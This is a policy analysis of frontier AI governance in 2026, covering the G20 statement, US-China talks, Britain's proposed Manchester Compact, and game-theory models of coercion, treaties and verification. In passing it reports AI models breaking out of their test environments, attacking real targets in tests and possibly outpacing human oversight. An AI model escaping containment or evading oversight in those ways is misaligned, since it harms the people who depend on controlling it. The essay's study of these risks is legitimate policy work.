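Under the third principle, a government worried about AI in hospitals should first look to its laws on medical devices. The principle is harder to apply to frontier risk. Most countries ban biological weapons, but those bans do not require a developer to find out whether its model could help someone make one. A government could fairly call this a novel problem and write a new rule for it. An American official might answer that laws on weapons and hacking already cover the harm. The statement does not appoint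 anyone to settle such a disagreement, so the principle discourages frontier rules without excluding them.

The statement also includes a request that members "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", while allowing them to take part in international discussions. Allies could use this wording to resist American pressure. If American officials attacked the EU's AI Act again, the Commission could reply that the United States had endorsed each member's right to make its own policy. But a country could also cite it to keep foreign inspectors out of its laboratories. Sovereignty would therefore help the fourth rung of the ladder, where each country regulates its own market, and hinder the fifth, which requires verification.

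Some passages concern trade more than AI. They call for technical standards and regulations to avoid "unnecessary obstacles to international trade", and for members to address forced technology transfer and unnecessary requirements to store data locally. American negotiators have put similar demands into their bilateral deals. But the language about obstacles comes almost directly from a World Trade Organization agreement that most of these countries accepted in the 1990s, so the EU and others gave up little by repeating it.

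The most useful line for safety is a request that members "advance measurement science for AI". China, India and Russia, which belong to the G20 but not to the network, have now supported, at least in words, the kind of work the network does. But the statement does not mention loss of control, biological weapons or AI-assisted cyberattacks. The word "safety" appears once, in a passage about comparing test data between trading partners. The ministers also affirm that consumers will decide through competition which models best meet their needs. That may work for judging a chatbot's usefulness, but customers have no way to tell whether the same model would help someone else attack a power grid.

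### Whether the statement rules out new regulators

The G20 ministers' published statement does not mention regulatory bodies. The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report, nevertheless says that the Carolina Principles call on countries to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance".

Bloomberg's reporters may have seen a longer version of the principles, since they also describe advice, absent from the statement, on weighing the downsides of delay and vetting technology with companies. If a longer version asks countries to avoid new regulators, the ministers left that request out of their own statement. They promised only to build "sovereign policy frameworks informed by" the principles. A government could therefore set up a frontier AI regulator without breaking that promise, though doing so would annoy Washington.

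Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that all G20 nations had endorsed the framework. The statement itself was issued on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". That wording may be deliberate, because Trump had said in late 2025 that he would not invite South Africa to the 2026 summit.

There is no public evidence that tariffs affected the vote. Bloomberg mentions US tariff pressure on the EU over digital rules only as background and does not connect it with the European endorsement. China and Russia also agreed, and Russia sells so little to the United States that a tariff threat would have little effect on it. The text was easy for every member to accept regardless of tariffs, since it is non-binding and full of phrases such as "taking into account national circumstances", and it did not require the EU to change the AI Act.

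Tariffs could still have had some influence without leaving evidence of it. A government in the middle of trade talks has good reason to avoid a dispute over a statement that commits it to nothing. But the United States entered the meeting with one specific demand, on new oversight bodies, and the published statement omits it. If fear of tariffs had dominated the drafting, the statement would probably have included that demand.

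European officials did not treat the endorsement as a change of mind. After the meeting, European commissioner Virkkunen told Bloomberg that attacks by rogue AI models would require governments to coordinate closely. Stan reports that the chair of the Financial Stability Board, a G20-linked body that monitors risks to the global financial system, told finance ministers that week that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

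### What Trump and Xi agreed

Any agreement on frontier risk would achieve little without the United States and China. The UN panel found that the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China roughly 15 percent. US and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump returned to office, a planned second round did not take place.

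Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The Chinese foreign ministry said afterwards that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and "agreed to launch government-to-government dialogue", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). Trump said they had discussed possibly working together on guardrails. Neither government had published an agenda or detailed arrangements when the Fudan analysis appeared on 25 May.

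Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest American account. He said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to make sure "non-state actors don't get a hold of these models". He believed China was willing to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. He also wanted to put American values into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". The Chinese ministry, by contrast, described the two countries as major AI powers that shared responsibility for AI development and governance.

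Keeping dangerous models from terrorists and criminals is an attractive place to start because neither government has to accept limits on itself. But it would quickly become awkward for China, whose leading developers publish their models' weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3. A serious protocol on non-state groups would have to specify which models are too dangerous to publish, and that rule would restrict Chinese companies much more than American ones, whose best models are mostly closed.

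Washington was also bargaining over chips. Reuters reported during the visit that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. The US Trade Representative said export controls were not a major topic at the meeting. Trump first said that the subject had not come up, then that it had. Nvidia had delivered none of the chips by late May. No public evidence links the approvals to the AI dialogue.

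Xi paid a return visit to Washington in late September, after a summer in which American and Chinese models had broken out of their test environments. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* advised low expectations. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had just called on developers to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. Trump disagreed, writing that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and presenting his own leadership as enough protection.

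China's response to the developers' warnings was mixed. Asked about the calls to slow down on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said fear-mongering would only disrupt global governance (Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026)). A day later he said countries should "promptly strengthen safeguards" to stop AI getting out of control. Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026) adds that China had just issued a new version of its AI safety framework and wants the United Nations to be the main channel for global rules. China therefore accepts loss of control as a problem for governments, which is more than the G20 statement does, but it suspects American companies of using the danger to hold others back.

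By the time of the visit, Trump was calling for AI to be left "exactly where it is". This set him apart even from Xi, according to *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026). On 29 September, China said it was willing to continue the government dialogue (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, despite some progress at the summit, and instead announced a voluntary accord with six American technology companies (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026).

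The two governments thus have a channel for talking about AI but no known shared rules. In July, Tanner and colleagues quoted anonymous specialists who thought the talks would have to become much more specific. They suggested joint responses to incidents involving open-weight models, or reporting of AI risks to the financial system. Either would fit Bessent's concern about criminals without requiring the two countries to trust each other's laboratories.

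### The Manchester Compact

Burnham had begun preparing his proposal before the Washington summit. In September he told reporters that Britain's relations with the EU, the United States and China, together with its AI Security Institute, could make it an "honest broker" for a worldwide deal. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Burnham was about to meet Trump for the first time as prime minister and planned to reassure him that Britain would take a measured approach. Trump had called warnings that AI threatens human existence a "HOAX".

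On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that humans must always retain control over AI systems, and that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a Manchester Compact. He set out four "guardrails" in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Each has some precedent:

| Burnham's guardrail | Closest existing measure |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | The EU's duty on developers to assess and reduce the risk of losing control |
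| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Reporting duties in the EU, South Korea and California |
| Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks | The EU's power to demand access to models; voluntary testing in Britain and the United States |
| The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Developers' safeguards and limits on who can use the strongest models |

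The first guardrail is the most ambitious because nobody knows how to guarantee it. The day before Burnham spoke, the two directors of Britain's AI Security Institute sent him a letter, which the government published at his request (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They told him that no known method makes a model consistently act as its developers intend, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*. They also saw no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

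The directors' main worry in the letter is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. Each generation of models could then arrive before people had understood the last one. The directors wrote that this prospect had come much closer in recent months. As one sign, they reported that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares.

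The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes the letter's conclusion that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The directors added that they remained "highly uncertain". The letter is a well-informed judgement rather than a measurement, though the institute had seen Mythos 5 attack real targets in its own tests that summer.

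Burnham's timetable is slow compared with the danger he described. The institute is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami, and Britain will host the leaders' summit in November 2027. If the UN panel's estimate holds, AI agents will be able to handle software tasks three to eight times as long by then. Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until that summit to act, and offered other countries the institute's expertise in the meantime.

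As of 5 December, leaders were due to adopt the Carolina Principles at the Miami summit later that month, so Britain would present its ideas on controlling frontier models at a meeting designed to endorse light regulation. The two texts can coexist, because the principles allow new rules for novel problems. Britain could argue that self-improving AI is such a problem, but it would be much harder to persuade Trump that the problem is real.

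The British text does not specify whether the compact would be legally binding. The G20 cannot make law, and its leaders usually issue declarations. Britain could propose a separate treaty for willing countries or persuade members to write the guardrails into their own laws. But it has postponed its own AI bill until after an international agreement, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

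Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have responded publicly to the compact by early December. Parts of it should appeal to China, which also talks about keeping AI from getting out of control, but China would rather negotiate at the UN. *How the UK should push for safer AI* (Krasodomski, 2026), a commentary for the think tank Chatham House, argues that Britain can lead on preventing loss of control but needs the support of both the US and China.

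The companies have been easier to reach. Burnham spoke to Amodei and to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before his announcement and planned to call Altman. He asked developers to be transparent and to let the institute evaluate their models. None of the three is known to have formally endorsed the compact. Amodei and Altman had called for a slower pace in September, so they might welcome common rules, but they may still object to a particular inspection.

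Three days after Burnham spoke, the White House announced deadlines for its own accord with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. By 31 December 2026, each company is to set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to check the safety of its models, including whether they get into computer systems in unexpected ways. The Thai news agency InfoQuest reports that independent board committees are to review compliance by 31 January 2027. *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the companies also agreed to establish minimum oversight standards by that January date.

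The accord comes close to Burnham's third guardrail, and it addresses the failures that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July. The Trump administration evidently accepts that outsiders should check frontier models. But the companies hire the auditors, the commitments are voluntary, and foreign governments have no known role. Britain could try to build on the accord by asking that auditors follow the standards its institute is about to publish. This would give the two countries a common method without asking Trump to sign a treaty.

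A shock might move governments faster than diplomacy would. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026), Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues argued that a crisis could lead to global coordination and that governments should prepare for one. Burnham made his proposal a week after a cyberattack forced services at Britain's work and pensions ministry offline. He said there was evidence that AI had assisted the attackers, and that Britain had seen more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

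## Does coercion make a binding agreement less likely?

The case that American coercion makes a binding agreement on frontier risk less likely has four steps:

- Governments that fear retaliation do not pass the national rules that a treaty would rely on.
- Governments that have seen Washington threaten new tariffs after signing a deal do not trust its signature on a treaty.
- Trade disputes use up goodwill that AI negotiators need.
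- Allies that feel exposed build their own frontier models or turn to China's.

The second step has the most evidence and the third has the least. Even if all four steps hold, obstacles that existed before 2025 may matter more than coercion. Threats to impose trade costs have also sometimes helped treaties succeed.

### National rules

Allies mostly kept the frontier AI rules they had already adopted. Britain is the only country where there is evidence that concern about Washington delayed a frontier AI bill. A government can also sign a treaty first and legislate afterwards, as Britain now intends to do.

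Climate policy gives some reason to doubt that order. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) reports that in 1992 the European Community proposed a carbon tax on condition that other rich countries adopted it too, and dropped the tax when they refused. Canada ratified the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, without adopting the policies needed to comply, and in 2005 its emissions were 30 percent above its target. A government that signed a frontier AI treaty without a law on frontier models could similarly have obligations to other states but no power to make developers meet them.

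Coercion that discourages laws regulating frontier AI developers would weaken a later treaty. But most of these developers are in the United States and China, so a treaty would depend mainly on what those two governments require of them. An American tariff threat against Britain does not affect whether Congress regulates OpenAI.

### American promises

The political scientist James Fearon helps explain why a partner's reliability matters. In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), he argues that states face two problems in almost every field, from arms control to trade. They first have to agree on one of several possible deals, and then keep one another from cheating on it.

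In Fearon's model of the second problem, each state gains for a while by cheating on a partner that complies. Once the partner notices, both stop cooperating for good. A state keeps the deal if

rΔ ≤ ln[(a + c) / (a − z)]

Here z is what the state gains per year from the deal, a is what it gains per year from undetected cheating, and c is what it loses per year once cooperation has collapsed. The discount rate r measures how little the state cares about the future, and Δ is the time its partner needs to detect cheating and respond. The condition must hold for both states. If detection and response take twice as long, the deal survives only between states that discount the future half as heavily.

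Fearon also discusses threats to abandon an existing arrangement unless the other side improves its terms. His most striking examples are trade wars threatened among rich countries, typically by the United States. Trump made a similar threat in June 2026, when he said that tariffs over digital services taxes would override deals already signed. An ally that expects Washington to reopen a deal should expect a lower z from that deal, which makes the condition harder to meet.

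Lopsided deals are also harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms is more tempted to cheat. A weak state may tolerate such terms because losing the deal would hurt it more. The United States might therefore be able to hold a small exporter to an unequal AI agreement, but it could not expect to hold China to one.

Reputation matters especially for a treaty on AI. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty that caps the computing power used to train a model. It argues that if no signatory can switch off another's data centres, the great powers would have few material reasons to comply, and the main one would be to protect their reputations.

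The United States has a poor record of staying in international agreements. It left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018, and its withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement took effect on 27 January 2026, as *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World* notes. Neither withdrawal was trade coercion, but they show that one president may abandon an agreement that another accepted. Other governments would worry about that even if Trump had never threatened a tariff over a digital rule.

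A treaty's text could not remove the worry either. Finke expects states to insist on a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, and he recommends four months' notice. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and he bases the notice period on this so that signatories could respond if an outsider began building one. Four months is short compared with the notice periods in other treaties, and it would give partners little time to adjust if an American president decided to leave.

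Still, states that distrust each other do reach agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union could limit their nuclear arsenals because each could check what the other was doing. A loss of American credibility makes an AI agreement more dependent on verification, the part governments are least ready to provide.

### Goodwill

Goodwill is hard to measure, and it is not part of Fearon's model, in which states cooperate because each gains. The record of the safety institutes fits the model fairly well. British and American testers kept working together through tariff threats and a suspended technology deal because both sides learned something from the work. No government is publicly known to have rejected a text on frontier risk out of anger about tariffs.

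Trade disputes could also do harm by making governments bargain harder. Fearon treats the first problem, choosing a deal, as a contest in which each state holds out in the hope that the other will concede. On average, states hold out longer the more they care about the future, because the winner enjoys the better terms for longer. This would be a serious difficulty for a frontier AI agreement, whose terms might determine which country leads in the technology for decades. Governments also have reason to hold something back if they expect each concession to Washington to bring another demand.

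### Self-reliance and China

The fourth step draws on the idea of weaponized interdependence. Global networks tend to grow unevenly, so a few hubs have most of the connections. Farrell and Newman (2019) argue in *Weaponized interdependence* that a state with legal authority over a hub can exploit it by gathering information from what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or by denying others access (the "chokepoint effect"). They tested the argument on the internet and on SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments.

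Farrell and Newman open with the US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement. Many of the penalties that followed applied to foreign firms, including some that might have had no presence in the United States, and European allies protested. The penalties were effective largely because so much of the world's finance depends on American institutions.

Frontier AI has hubs of this kind, since a few American companies run most of the leading models. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was a chokepoint in this sense. Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity to Washington may also create a small panopticon effect, because some of that activity will involve foreign users. Farrell and Newman warn that states may overuse such tools and that their targets will respond. A government that has lost access once has reason to look for a supplier that Washington cannot control.

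But governments would probably want some independence even without American coercion. In *Digital Disintegration*, Weymouth (2025) attributes the division of the digital economy mainly to the power of private companies. He notes that Nvidia supplies 92 percent of the graphics processors in data centres, and that Taiwan's TSMC accounts for 65 percent of the world's contract chipmaking output. He argues that states respond to this power with export controls (as in the US), digital services taxes (as in Europe) and bans on foreign platforms. They also form what he calls techno-blocs, alliances of governments and AI companies that share chips, energy or market access.

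Weymouth adds that a country can belong to several blocs at once, so an ally that buys Chinese models or joins a Chinese initiative may still sign an agreement with the United States. The greater risk to a treaty is that governments would settle AI questions inside their blocs and lose interest in common rules.

### An invented example

This example uses invented numbers to show when a threat of retaliation changes an ally's decision. Suppose the ally is considering a treaty on frontier AI risk. Joining would bring it a benefit of 2 + 10q, where q is the chance that the United States also joins. The 2 is what the ally gains from working with other members, for instance by sharing incident reports. The 10 is larger because a treaty that covers American developers would prevent much more harm. Complying costs the ally 4.

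Without any threat, the ally joins if 2 + 10q exceeds 4, that is, if q exceeds 0.2. Now suppose there is a 20 percent chance that Washington would retaliate against the ally for joining, which would reduce the ally's payoff by 20. The expected loss is 0.2 × 20 = 4, so the benefit must now exceed 8, and the ally joins only if q exceeds 0.6.

| Ally's net gain from joining rather than staying out | q = 0 | q = 0.4 | q = 0.8 |
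|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | −2 | 2 | 6 |
| Expected penalty of 4 for joining | −6 | −2 | 2 |
| Expected penalty of 4 for staying out | 2 | 6 | 10 |

When the chance that the United States joins (q) is 0.4, the ally would join if it were not for the threat of retaliation. When q is 0.8, the ally joins despite the threat. When q is zero, the ally stays out even without a threat, because a treaty without the United States is not worth the burden of complying. The deal can therefore fail simply because the United States stays out, and coercion makes a difference only if the United States has a reasonable chance of joining but is not certain to.

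The example probably exaggerates the effect of the threat, because it assumes that retaliation is equally likely whether or not the United States joins the treaty. If the United States had joined, it would have little reason to punish others for joining. If retaliation were possible only when the United States stayed out, its expected cost would be 4(1 − q), and the ally would join if q exceeded about 0.43.

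Analysts can also easily blame a threat for a failure that has another cause. An administration that threatens allies over AI rules is unlikely to sign a treaty containing such rules, so a high threat and a low q tend to occur together. The Trump administration says it totally rejects global governance of AI, which puts q for a binding treaty close to zero for now. If the example is roughly right, allies would have little reason to join now even if Washington promised never to retaliate.

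In the last row of the table, the penalty falls on countries that stay out rather than on those that join. Joining is then worthwhile at any q. Even if the United States is certain to stay out, the ally loses 2 by joining but expects to lose 4 by refusing.

### Threats that support a treaty

The reversed threat has a precedent in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. The protocol bans members from trading those chemicals, or products that contain them, with non-members. Barrett reports that members never had to impose the ban, because the threat was enough to change other countries' behaviour.

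The threat was credible because carrying it out would have served the members' own interests by stopping production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Barrett also explained in an interview with State of the Planet (2019), a Columbia University publication, that staying out becomes costly once many countries are in, because an outsider cannot trade the chemicals with any of them. According to Barrett (2024), the Kigali Amendment, which extends the protocol to a group of powerful greenhouse gases, uses a trade measure in the same way.

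Trade can also serve as a reward. Negotiating separate subjects together, known as issue linkage, lets a country accept a loss on one subject in return for a gain on another. Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman (2022), in *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy*, found that countries that liberalised trade ratified amendments to the Montreal Protocol faster. This association may not be causal, since governments that favour open trade may also be more willing to ratify treaties. *Addressing the negative externalities of trade* describes "package treaties", which combine binding commitments to liberalise trade with binding duties on matters such as labour or the environment.

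The American trade deals of 2025 and 2026, which exchange lower tariffs for limits on digital rules, are also a form of issue linkage. Washington could use the same kind of deal to reward countries that require developers to report serious incidents. Linking trade to AI therefore helps or harms safety depending on what the stronger country asks for.

### What climate clubs add

In *Climate Clubs*, the economist William Nordhaus (2015) calculates how large a penalty on outsiders would have to be to make countries join a climate agreement. Under his proposal, members agree on a minimum carbon price, such as $25 per ton, and each enforce it at home. They also charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff need not relate to the carbon in a product, because its purpose is to make countries join.

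Nordhaus tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff in a model with 15 countries and regions. No country joined the agreement when the tariff was zero. With a carbon price of $25, a 3 percent tariff was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. With a price of $100, many countries stayed out even when the tariff was 10 percent, because they preferred to pay it.

He gives the United States as an example, assuming all other rich countries have joined and the carbon price is $25. Without a tariff, the United States would be $8.2 billion a year worse off inside the club than outside. With a 4 percent tariff on outsiders, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside. Much of that gain comes from the tariffs it would charge the remaining outsiders.

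Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, which is doubtful if the outsider is a large economy. *Can Trade Policy Mitigate Climate Change?* (Farrokhi and Lashkaripour, 2025) uses a more detailed model of trade in which outsiders can retaliate, and sets the carbon price at the highest level that every country would accept. In this model, a club founded by the EU alone achieves 33 percent of the ideal cut in emissions, while one founded by the EU, the United States and China achieves 68 percent.

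Both models suggest that a modest penalty can support modest obligations but not very demanding ones. An AI club that required incident reports might need only a small tariff to attract members. Requiring developers to stop training more capable models would be much more like requiring a $100 carbon price, and a country that led in AI might gladly accept the tariff instead of joining. Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's results also suggest that it matters a great deal whether the United States and China are among the founders.

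Allies also have some leverage. When the United States kept its 2002 steel tariffs after losing a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO), the EU prepared tariffs on politically sensitive goods, including Florida citrus fruit, less than a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. But the WTO had already ruled for the EU, and no comparable body could rule that the United States should join an AI treaty.

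### Why frontier AI is harder

Penalizing countries for staying out of an agreement works best when there are many countries and none is indispensable. Frontier AI has very few developers, and nearly all of them are in the United States and China. The UN panel estimates that these two countries hold about 90 percent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, so a club of everyone else would start with about a tenth of that computing power. Its members would be trying to pressure the two countries best able to retaliate.

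A ban based on the Montreal Protocol would stop members from using non-members' models. If the United States stayed out, members would lose most of the world's best models, and their hospitals and software companies would suffer along with American developers. Barrett points out that more severe punishments are generally less credible. General tariffs would avoid that problem, but he warns that blunt trade restrictions in support of an agreement that others think unfair would lack legitimacy and could start a trade war.

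Such a coalition would also have to hold together. Drezner (2000) found that joint economic sanctions usually fail because of poor enforcement rather than disagreement over what to do, as companies find ways round them and governments stop applying them. A European country whose companies wanted an American model would have an obvious reason to stop enforcing its restrictions too.

The ozone treaty had other advantages that an agreement on frontier AI would lack. The companies that made the harmful chemicals were also the best placed to make the substitutes, so the treaty gave them a new market to replace the one it closed. Rich countries compensated poorer ones for the cost of complying, and had paid $2.27 billion by July 2007. A limit on dangerous AI abilities would leave developers with no obvious substitute to sell, although requiring them to test models would cost them much less.

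Governments also have no single number for frontier risk comparable to a carbon price, which they can look up in one another's laws. Their risk thresholds differ, and the American threshold for hacking is secret.

The most serious difference may be that cheating on an AI agreement is easier to hide. Trading large quantities of a banned chemical requires someone to ship it and someone to receive it, but a developer can improve a model inside a data centre without outsiders noticing. In Fearon's terms, this makes Δ large, which gives each side more time to profit from cheating before being caught.

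### Verification

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) starts from the principle that an agreement on frontier AI must control any computing capacity large enough to be used to break it. Inspectors must then stop anyone from acquiring chips outside the agreement, find chips that are already outside it, and keep controlled chips from leaving it. All three tasks become harder if developers learn to produce dangerous abilities with less computing power, because more people could then break the agreement.

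Finke notes that a limit on computing power would not stop progress, because better training methods and data would continue to improve models. A strict agreement might therefore have to restrict some research too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 broad ways to check compliance with such restrictions. According to the paper, the choice of inspectors affects both the security risk and the chance that governments will accept them. A team that included Chinese officials might reassure Beijing but be unacceptable to an American developer with military contracts.

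Even good verification might not work for long. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a pause in frontier development by two rival countries. In the model, each country keeps adding computing power during the pause because companies continue to build data centres. The longer the pause has lasted, the faster a country that secretly restarts development can advance, and the less time its rival has to respond.

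Gan's example assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that the second country begins six months behind. At the start of the pause, that country would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, but two years into the pause it would need only 5.74 months. As this time shrinks, the countries have to monitor each other more closely, which costs more. After 18.9 months of the pause, the cost of monitoring exceeds what they gain from cooperating.

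| Change to Gan's example | How long the agreement can last |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Both countries do verified safety research | 25.5 months |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 months |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot begin |

The figures depend on assumed values for each country's gains and the cost of monitoring, so they illustrate a scenario and do not predict how long a real pause would last. The monitoring cost also leaves out a danger stressed in arms control research, that inspections may reveal a country's military secrets to its rival. The model is still useful for testing proposals such as Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would pause for five years.

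American chip controls that slow China's AI research could make an agreement easier to police, even if they make China less willing to negotiate one. In Gan's model, if the second country had as much computing power as the leader, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If the controls instead push China to produce enough chips of its own, they would eventually make an agreement harder to police.

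The same kind of pressure could help enforce a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that members respond to violations first with diplomacy and economic sanctions. It also states that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty, and suggests starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

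### Obstacles older than the tariffs

Governments had not negotiated a binding agreement on frontier risk by the time Trump returned to office, and coercion cannot explain that. But only 14 months had passed since the Bletchley summit, which is not long for a new subject, so the lack of an agreement by then does not show that governments would never have reached one.

Fearon's work suggests one explanation for the lack of talks. States have no reason to negotiate seriously if they expect to be unable to enforce any deal. If officials believed nobody could verify limits on frontier models, they would have had good reason to stay with declarations, regardless of US trade policy.

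The rivalry between the United States and China also predates the recent trade coercion. *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025), a study from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, describes the results of US-China talks under Biden as modest. It names three obstacles to further cooperation: growing competition between the two countries' AI industries, disagreement about the role of the United Nations, and different values. Treating American allies better would not remove any of these obstacles.

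But coercion is part of this rivalry. Washington uses chips and tariffs against China as well as its own allies, and Beijing can reasonably suspect that an American safety proposal is another way to hold it back. Allies could help reduce that suspicion by proposing rules themselves, as Burnham hopes to do, but they would be less convincing if China believed they were acting under American pressure.

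Companies have strong financial reasons to oppose a strict agreement. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that AI companies give staff much of their pay in shares, so executives' wealth depends on profits from frontier models. Large technology companies also make up so much of the American stock market that limiting those profits could hurt investors generally. An American president would therefore face pressure from many people outside the AI industry.

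The companies' behaviour has been mixed. Most leading developers signed the EU's code of practice, and in September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for a slower pace. A developer may prefer to follow a rule that also binds its rivals rather than slow down alone. So company opposition is probably a smaller obstacle to common testing and incident reports than to a pause, which would stop companies from earning a return on the data centres they are building.

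### Whether only a crisis will move governments

Some analysts doubt that ordinary diplomacy can overcome the obstacles to a binding agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. If they are right, coercion's effect on today's negotiations matters little, because those negotiations would not have produced a treaty anyway.

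The history of nuclear weapons gives this argument some support. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban Missile Crisis would lead to nuclear war at one in three or more. Finke thinks such strong beliefs about the danger explain why states later accepted international inspections they might otherwise have rejected as costly and intrusive. However, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires most of its members to accept those inspections, opened for signature only in 1968, six years after the crisis, and AI could change a great deal in that time.

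Governments responded quickly to the smaller shocks of 2026, but they did not move towards a treaty. Mythos Preview and the July break-ins helped bring about more testing and a voluntary accord in Washington, but the June access order, also a response to a security scare, cut off the allies the United States would need to cooperate with. Frightened governments may act alone first, especially if they control something that others need.

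Coercion could do more damage in a crisis than it does now. Governments would have little time to write new laws or agree on testing methods, so they would have to rely on existing ones. If a model from an American developer caused a disaster, other countries would want their own experts to examine it before accepting the US government's explanation. A delay like the one British testers faced in September 2026 could leave allies without independent evidence when they had to decide how to respond.
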